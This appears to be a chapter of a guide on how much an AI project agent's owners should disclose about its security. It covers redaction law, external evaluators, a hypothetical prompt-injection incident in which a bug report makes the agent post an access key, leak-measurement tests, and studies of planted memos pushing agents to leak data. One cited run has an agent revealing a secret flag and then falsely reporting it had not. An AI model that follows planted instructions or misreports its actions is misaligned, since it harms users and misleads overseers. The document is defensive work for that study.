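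| Rule, as adopted | What the publisher must release | What it may withhold | Must it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers' safety frameworks; reports on new frontier models | What it needs to withhold to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | Yes. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason, as far as that reason allows, and keep the full text for five years |
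| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter (2025) | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Anything that would undermine safety or security measures; sensitive commercial information | Not to the public. The EU's AI Office sees the full framework |
| US securities rule on cyber incidents (2023) | The nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a serious incident, within four business days of judging it material to investors | Technical details of systems, weaknesses or the planned response, if they would hinder that response | No |

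The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also allowed redactions, on grounds that included public safety, trade secrets, and the privacy of employees and customers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that would bring it closer to California's law, so a publisher should work from the amended text.

The EU code is voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is mandatory. It requires makers to put a risk assessment in their technical documentation, which they keep for the authorities and need not publish. The risk information they must supply with the product is narrower and covers known or foreseeable circumstances of use that could create significant security risks. Kohnfelder and Shostack therefore go too far when they call the Act "tantamount to requiring" public threat models from late 2027.

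California's duty to explain is worth copying even where no law requires it. It doesn't conflict with the advice to leave no visible gaps in the project agent's public comments, because each comment concerns a single bug report, while a sentence in a yearly statement such as "we have left out how we screen incoming text, because attackers could use it" applies equally to every report. That sentence also lets readers judge how far to trust the rest of the statement.

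### A report in two versions

Redaction can also change a report's message. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

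*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less firm. It put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. If that estimate was right, the public statement was true by a margin of 1.5%, but readers could not tell that the margin was so small or so uncertain. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

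The report concerned research speed, but security reports can go wrong in the same way. An owner who writes "our detector met its target" when it missed the target in one test and barely passed in another hides the uncertainty as well as the data. Withholding the test cases may be justified, but withholding the fact that the result was borderline protects only the owner, since an attacker can do little with that fact.

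METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. It judged that the publicly stated reasons justified Anthropic's redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately.

### Giving evaluators what the public can't see

METR's reviews handle secrecy differently, by having an independent evaluator read the full evidence and tell the public what it supports. This works only if the evaluator can also say what the public version leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, apart from cases noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore assume that the conclusions rest mostly on published information.

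In November, METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but still thought them right, for commercial reasons and because the details could serve others as a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

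Anthropic has agreed to give METR closer access for future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

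Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.

These terms followed an argument over what evaluators could publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over this in early October, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over full reports. The companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. But evaluators sometimes need the information a company most wants to protect in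 order to judge the risk, so the two sides can disagree about a redaction in good faith.

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessment programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The work is shorter and narrower in subject than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests.

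Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics argue that the programme falls short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's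 promise.

Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. That right may matter as much as the amount of access, because readers can fairly judge findings based on little access if the evaluator says so. If an evaluator can't mention a redaction, readers may be overconfident in the findings, even when the evaluator saw a great deal.

Evaluators can test defences and publish the results without explaining how to get past the defences. In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's one-sentence summary gives the duration, target and result, but doesn't explain how to repeat the attacks.

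The project's maintainers can't host a team of evaluators, but they could ask a maintainer of an unrelated project to read the relevant log entries and publicly confirm that a written account matches them.

### An incident notice for the project agent

Suppose the project agent leaks a secret before the maintainers have switched it to fixed comments. On Tuesday 12 May, a stranger uses a report to persuade the agent to open a file of test settings and post its contents in a comment. The file contains an access key for the outside service that stores the project's test results. A contributor notices the comment two and a half hours later. The maintainers delete it and cancel the key, then find that somebody has already used the key to download the results, which include the email addresses of 31 contributors.

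One maintainer, anxious to be honest, drafts this:

> On Tuesday a bug report tricked our agent into posting a settings file. The report scored 74 on our injection detector, which blocks only at 80. The gate protects the credentials folder, but we never wrote a rule for the settings folder, which holds two more keys that we plan to move next week. We didn't catch this sooner because we read the log only on Mondays.

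Every sentence is true, and the draft is dangerous. It gives a new attacker the threshold, the location of two live keys, a deadline for stealing them and the best day to try. It also never mentions the 31 contributors, because the author was thinking about the system and not about the people who use it. Another maintainer, alarmed by the first draft, offers a replacement:

> We recently identified an issue affecting part of our automated tooling. We acted quickly to resolve it and have no reason to believe that users were harmed. We take security very seriously and are always reviewing our processes.

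This notice is useless to every reader in the table. Users can't tell whether to reinstall the software, and the maintainers of another project with the same harness can't tell that they should check anything. The assurance about harm is also false, since someone has the contributors' addresses. When those contributors start to receive fraudulent emails, they will have good reason to doubt the next notice.

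Before publishing a better one, the maintainers move the two remaining keys out of the agent's reach and switch its comments to fixed wording. They also email the 31 contributors that evening, because those people face a risk that grows with every hour of delay. If EU privacy law applies to the project, the maintainers may have 72 hours to notify a regulator as well. On Wednesday they publish this:

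> On 12 May, between 14:10 and 16:45 UTC, a comment by our bug-report agent showed an access key for the service that stores our test results. Someone had written a bug report that made the agent post it. We have deleted the comment and cancelled the key. The service records every use of the key, and someone used it once, at 15:20, to download test results that include the email addresses of 31 contributors. We have written to all of them, and they should be wary of emails that claim to come from this project. The key does not allow anyone to publish new versions. We have compared every version released this month with our own copies, and they match, so you do not need to reinstall anything. The agent can no longer open any file that holds a key, and it now posts only fixed messages and test results. If you run an agent that reads text from strangers, you may want to check which keys it can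 reach and whether it can post their contents. We have left out how the report got past our checks because that would help someone try again, but the supplier of the software that runs the agent has the details. A maintainer of an unrelated project has read our records and agrees with this account. We will update this notice by 12 June.

The times let contributors work out whether an odd message arrived before or after the theft. The notice describes the check behind its assurance about published versions, so readers can judge how strong that assurance is. "The service records every use" supports "we found no other use", which would mean little without records.

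An attacker learns from this notice that hidden instructions once worked on the agent and that the project has some kind of checks. The first fact is of little use now that the agent has no keys to reveal, and most attackers would have assumed the second. The notice leaves out the detector's score, the threshold and the day the logs are read, none of which would change what an honest reader does next.

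The person who wrote the malicious report already knows the wording that got through, so leaving it out protects the project only from other people. The maintainers therefore had to move the other keys before they published. They should also start reading the log more than once a week, and they don't need to announce the change.

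## Testing how much an outsider can infer

The incident notice left out the injection detector's threshold and the log's timetable, but strangers might still work out such facts from the project agent's behaviour. The maintainers can test how likely that is with a guessing test, in which they change a hidden setting at random many times and ask a tester who sees only what a stranger would see to name the setting each time. If the tester does better than chance, the agent is leaking information about the setting.

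Researchers measure leaks from ordinary software in much the same way. In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) ran systems on chosen secrets, recorded the outputs, and trained programs to guess the secrets from them. They compared the programs' errors with those of someone who knows only how common each secret is.

### The procedure

1. List the security facts that the owner has decided to keep secret, with the possible values of each. Suppose the project's maintainers choose two permissions: whether the agent may install extra packages without asking, and whether it may contact outside websites. Each is on or off, which gives four settings.
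2. Fix what the tester may observe. A tester who plays a stranger can file reports, read the public comments and time them, but can't open the log. The maintainers should repeat the test for any other observer who worries them.
3. Make a copy of the system with fake credentials, and let a program pick the setting at random before each session. The program stores its choice where the tester can't read it. The reports stay the same under every setting, and the copy keeps no memory of earlier sessions.
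4. Show the tester some practice sessions with the settings revealed, then have them guess the setting in new sessions from the outputs alone. The practice is fair because a stranger could install the same harness at home and watch how it behaves under each setting.
5. Compare the score with chance. Four equally likely settings give a blind guesser 25%. If the program picked one setting 70% of the time, a tester who always named it would score 70% and learn nothing.
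6. Repeat over many sessions. Some of the tests should let the tester see several sessions under one setting before guessing, because a real attacker can file more than one report.

### A worked example

Four equally likely settings carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose the tester is right in 140 of 200 sessions, or 70%, and the wrong guesses fall evenly on the other three settings. With n settings and accuracy a, the guesses reveal this much per session:

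I = log₂ n + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ ((1 − a) ÷ (n − 1))

For the project agent, that is 2 − 0.36 − 1.00 = 0.64 bits. The tester explains that the agent's comments list the tests it skipped, usually because it lacked a package or couldn't reach a website.

The maintainers change the comments to cover only tests that need neither permission, and run 200 new sessions. The tester is now right in 60 of them (30%), and the formula gives about 0.01 bits per session. A blind guesser, who would be right 25% of the time on average, would do at least this well in about 6% of such trials, so the maintainers can't rule out chance. They also can't conclude that the leak is gone, because with only 200 sessions the tester's true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 37%, which would mean about 0.05 bits per session.

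Small leaks matter because attackers can combine them. At 70% accuracy, a stranger who filed five reports and took the most common guess would name the right setting 91% of the time. If the true accuracy were 30%, the stranger would need roughly 350 reports to be right about as often, which a script could file. These figures assume that the setting stays the same and that each session gives an independent clue, since more sessions don't help if they all repeat the same misleading clue.

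The result in bits also depends on the kind of attacker the measure assumes. According to Cherubin and colleagues, mutual information, the measure used above, suits an attacker who can keep guessing. Another common measure, min-entropy leakage, suits one who gets a single try. It compares the chance of a correct guess with and without the outputs, so the first test gives log₂ (0.70 ÷ 0.25) = 1.49 bits instead of 0.64. A report of the test should therefore include the plain accuracy, the chance level and the number of sessions.

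### Telling a leak from ordinary variation

A language model rarely words a comment the same way twice, so a difference between two comments is poor evidence of a leak. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Claws in Plain Sight* when they tested whether a person's income influenced an agent's tool calls. The agent drafted product offers and could see the income, but had instructions not to use it. The researchers set the income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, kept everything else the same, and ran 60 calls on two DeepSeek models.

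They found differences in 58 of 60 pairs of calls with different incomes, but also in all 120 pairs with the same income, mostly in wording, so these differences alone don't show a leak. The product tier, the field most likely to reveal income, was "standard" in all 60 calls. They also used a permutation test, which shuffles the incomes among the calls and counts how often chance alone produces as strong a pattern. Chance would match even the strongest pattern they found about 12% of the time.

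A negative result like this could also mean that the test can't detect leaks. Dong and colleagues checked for this by letting the agent choose the tier according to income. The tier then matched the income in all 30 calls, a leak of the full log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The project's maintainers can do the same with a version of the agent that deliberately leaks, for instance by adding a certain word to its comments whenever it is allowed to contact websites. If the tester misses this signal, a score near 25% on the real agent is little evidence that it doesn't leak.

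### Better testers

A tester who submits the same reports every time, without adapting them to the agent's responses, will probably underestimate how much the agent leaks. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester that infers what an agent remembers about its user by making only ordinary requests. If the agent recommends vegetarian restaurants when nobody mentioned diet, the tester might next ask it to arrange catering, to see whether the preference appears again. The tester accepts a conclusion only if the agent's later choices support it and none contradicts it.

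The tester's score ran from 0 to 1, with points lost for both missed facts and false ones. It scored 0.003 from the text of the agent's first reply alone, 0.281 after a fixed sequence of about 15 follow-up requests, and 0.651 when it chose the same number of requests as it went along. An owner who checks only single replies, or uses a fixed list of questions, could therefore miss most of what an outsider would learn by adapting their questions to the agent's replies.

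No method of guessing is best for every system, so Cherubin and colleagues recommend trying several. On one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, a method that only counts outputs it has seen before needed 35,016 examples for a reliable estimate, while one that treats similar outputs alike needed 333. The second method seems better suited to an agent whose comments vary in wording. The maintainers could have a person, a language model and a simple statistical program each guess in practice sessions, then score only the best guesser on new sessions, so that they don't pick one that was merely lucky in the final test.

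### The value of each fact

A score in bits gives every fact the same weight, however useful it is to an attacker. Suppose an attack works only if the agent may both install packages and contact websites, and a failed attempt alerts the maintainers. Suppose also that the agent's comments always reveal when it has this setting, but don't help distinguish the other three. The tester would be right 50% of the time, which makes the leak look less serious than in the worked example, where the tester was right 70% of the time. But an attacker who relied on the 70% guesses would attack the wrong setting three times in ten, while an attacker who read these comments would never do so.

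*Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) describes a measure that accounts for some secrets being worth more to an attacker than others. A gain function assigns a value to each guess, given the true secret, and the measure is the attacker's expected gain from one guess. The maintainers would have to estimate these values, which is difficult, but even rough estimates are better than treating the day the logs are read and the website permission as equally valuable because each takes a few bits to describe.

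### Why whole sessions need checking

The score also covers only the channels the tester could see. The final reply is the easiest to check, but data often leaks elsewhere. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined 4,979 traces from systems in which several agents work together. In 41.7% of the privacy violations, the final output passed inspection but sensitive data had leaked in messages between agents or into stored memory. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) scores agents from the logs of the services that receive their tool calls, because an agent may send private data to the wrong place before it writes a harmless answer.

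In a joint study by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes, Baek and colleagues gave three models 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks with no attacker involved. Each institute ran every task ten times per model on its own software, for a total of 720 runs. In one task, a customer's refund needed a supervisor's approval because of an internal risk flag. In one run of this task, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the flag, but then told the customer about the "critical" risk level and the "flagged" watchlist status. It finally reported that it had revealed neither.

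A reviewer who read only the agent's reasoning or its closing report would have passed that run. Baek and colleagues gave a judging model the whole session and 5 to 15 factual yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether an email contained an API key. People who checked a sample of the sessions agreed with the judging model on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

They also scored safety separately from correctness, because an agent that fails early has no chance to leak. In one run, an agent that had to summarise a project's issues read only their titles and never opened the sensitive text. The judging model rated this safe, but a human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable". The guessing test also needs to mark a session "not applicable" if the project agent crashes before it tries to install anything, because that session gives no evidence of how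 well the agent hides the permission.

No model was fully correct and safe across all the tasks. Between 15% and 58% of runs met every criterion, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. One model's rate was 58.3% on Singapore's tasks in Singapore's software and 35.0% on the same tasks in Korea's software, so an owner shouldn't expect another team's rates to apply to their own agent.

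### Disclosure through tool calls

Dong and colleagues' main experiment tested how an agent responds to pressure to include information in a tool call. The agent could see an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A memo of the kind an attacker might plant claimed, with varying insistence, that the fields were required for compliance. The researchers ran each combination of six pressure levels and four privacy instruction levels once on each of five models, for 120 sessions.

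In 60 of the 120 sessions, the tool call contained at least one protected value. The agent could see a privacy rule in 90 sessions, and 40 of those leaked anyway. The strictest rule, which stated that it took precedence over any memo, reduced leaks to 8 of 30 sessions, all from the three Claude models. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions overall and never wrote anything that suggested they were making an exception. Someone who monitored only what the models wrote around the tool call would have had little warning of the leaks.

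The rates come from one invented task, and the researchers captured the tool calls without sending them anywhere. Some sessions also counted as safe only because the scoring program found no tool call it could read. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, with leaks in 5 of 24 sessions, but only 14 of its responses contained a readable tool call. Among those 14, the rate was 36%.

Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the values in each tool call against a list of what may be sent to which recipient, and blocks prohibited calls before they run. In a small test, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. It recognises only exact copies and a few registered conversions, such as an income converted to an income tier, so it would miss a paraphrase.

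### What carries over to security state

Most of these studies concern personal data, so their methods are more useful here than their leak rates, which don't show how often agents reveal their permissions. One of Baek and colleagues' tasks is close to the project agent's situation. The agent had to look up software flaws and write public issues about them, and it would come across internal addresses, access tokens and details of how to exploit the flaws as it worked. In Korea's runs, the models met at least 97% of the correctness criteria on this task but handled all the data safely in only 10% of runs.

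Agents in that study usually protected obvious secrets such as passwords, but did worse when they had to judge from context what was sensitive. A list of allowed commands looks harmless, so agents may protect it less reliably than a password, though none of these studies tested that. The pressure in Dong and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt, for example by writing a bug report that claims the maintainers need the agent's settings to reproduce a fault.

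Personal data and permissions also leak differently. Personal data is usually in the model's context, so a scorer can search the output for copies of it. The project agent reveals its permissions mostly through what it does, such as which tests it skips, so a search for copies would find nothing. The guessing test detects this kind of leak, and it is easier to run on permissions than on personal facts because a permission has only a few possible values.

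### Giving the attacker the rules

The guessing test measures how much information leaks, but not how much harm the leak does. A second test is based on Kerckhoffs's assumption that the attacker already knows the design. The owner reveals the rules and checks whether the defence still works.

Ma and colleagues did this with MetaPermit, the gate in which a model answers five questions about each tool call and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. They gave the gate malicious calls directly, such as a payment to the attacker's account, because an agent that ignores a malicious instruction never proposes the call, so the gate would not be tested. They also planted text containing the questions, the possible answers and the rule for allowing a call, along with instructions to the model on which answers to give.

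The test started with 105 cases, but ten were excluded because they had no malicious call. The gate blocked the malicious call in all 95 remaining cases, with or without the planted text. That text made the model rate a risky action as low-risk in 16.8% of cases, but it never changed the model's answer on whether the call's arguments matched the user's request, and that answer was enough to block every call.

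Zero failures in 95 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Ma and colleagues used only one model and one way of disclosing the rules, and their attacker didn't revise the text after each failed attempt. They describe their safety claims as empirical because the fixed rules can't check whether the model's answers are right.

The project's maintainers could run both kinds of test together by having two teams attack copies of the agent for the same number of hours. One team has only public information, and the other also gets the settings file, the detector's name and its threshold. If both teams fail, a leak of those facts is unlikely to matter much. If only the informed team succeeds, the project is relying on secrecy, and the maintainers should strengthen the gate before they put more effort into hiding its rules.

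### The cost to honest users

The maintainers should measure usefulness in the same sessions as leakage, because an agent that posted the same comment on every report would leak nothing but be useless. Ma and colleagues report the share of cases in which the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed. On one model, only 0.27% of attacks succeeded against a rival defence called CaMeL, but the agent finished the task safely in just 25.8% of cases, compared with 53.9% with MetaPermit. With no defence, it did so in 61.5% of cases, because that model resisted most attacks unaided. On a second model, which resisted far fewer, MetaPermit cut successful attacks from 26.5% to zero and barely changed the share of safely finished tasks. The same defence can therefore reduce an agent's usefulness on one model and hardly affect it on another.

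Leakage also looks lower when agents complete fewer tasks. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested how often ten agents took in data that their task didn't call for. The rate was higher for every agent when the researchers counted only completed tasks, because refusals had lowered the overall rate. An owner should report leakage for completed tasks as well as overall.

Reducing leakage may unavoidably make an agent somewhat less useful. Li and colleagues tried three defences against their tester. Two of them check each response separately, and after 16 follow-up requests the tester still recovered about 65% and 90% of what it got with no defence. The third withholds choices that would have been different without the user's data. On one set of tasks it reduced the recovery score to 0.260, compared with 0.324 for the better of the other two, but the agent's task score fell from 0.664 to 0.482. Permissions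 present a similar problem, because the project agent is allowed to install packages so that it can run more tests.

### Fake credentials as alarms

Testing happens on a copy, before or between attacks. On the real system, the maintainers can plant fake credentials as alarms, like the canaries Dragos put in its prompts. These decoys are called honeytokens, and *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with sorting them into fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. A related decoy, the honeyword, is a fake password stored beside a real one so that someone who steals the list can't tell which to use.

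Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, calculate the chance that a thief sets off such an alarm. Suppose the model can see m real credentials and k fake ones, the thief takes one at random, and the detector misses a stolen fake with probability β. Then

P(alarm) = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

With two real keys, six fakes and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detecting a thief who takes one key is about 74%. It falls towards zero if the thief can tell the real keys from the fakes, for example because a note beside one key explains what it opens. The formula also gives a reason to remove real keys from the agent's reach, because with no real keys (m = 0), any key a thief takes is a fake.

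Fake keys don't catch a stranger who works out the agent's permissions from its comments, because that stranger never takes a key. Chauhan and Revankar also tried keeping a running total of how much each conversation had revealed. They made up 50 conversations of 20 turns, each conversation containing several small leaks. The running total caught 90% of them, compared with 12% for a filter that judged each turn separately. The running total missed conversations in which the leaks came early and the attacker then left, and an attacker could reset it by starting a new conversation. On a public project, the total would have to cover all reports from all accounts, and what honest contributors were told would also count towards the limit.

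### What to change first after a leak

When a test or an alarm reveals a leak, rewording whatever gave the fact away should rarely be the first step, because anyone who has already learned the fact will still know it. The maintainers should save the log and then work in this order.

1. Cancel any credential that got out. Issue the replacement only after closing the leak, or the agent may reveal that one too.
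2. Fix any weakness that the fact exposes. If strangers may know that the agent can contact any website, limit it to the few sites the tests need, or pause the agent until that is done.
3. Close the route by which the fact escaped, such as the list of skipped tests. Look for the same route elsewhere, including error messages and the pages that show test results.
4. Change the facts that are easy to change, such as the detector's threshold or the day someone reads the log. A new threshold chosen before step 3 would leak in the same way as the old one.
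5. Treat everything else as public, and repeat the test in which the attacker knows the rules.
6. Run the guessing test again on new sessions, with the original tester and with someone who has never seen the old version. The first knows where to look, and the second may find something else.

The maintainers should also search the log for reports like the ones that worked for the tester, since a stranger may have found the leak first.
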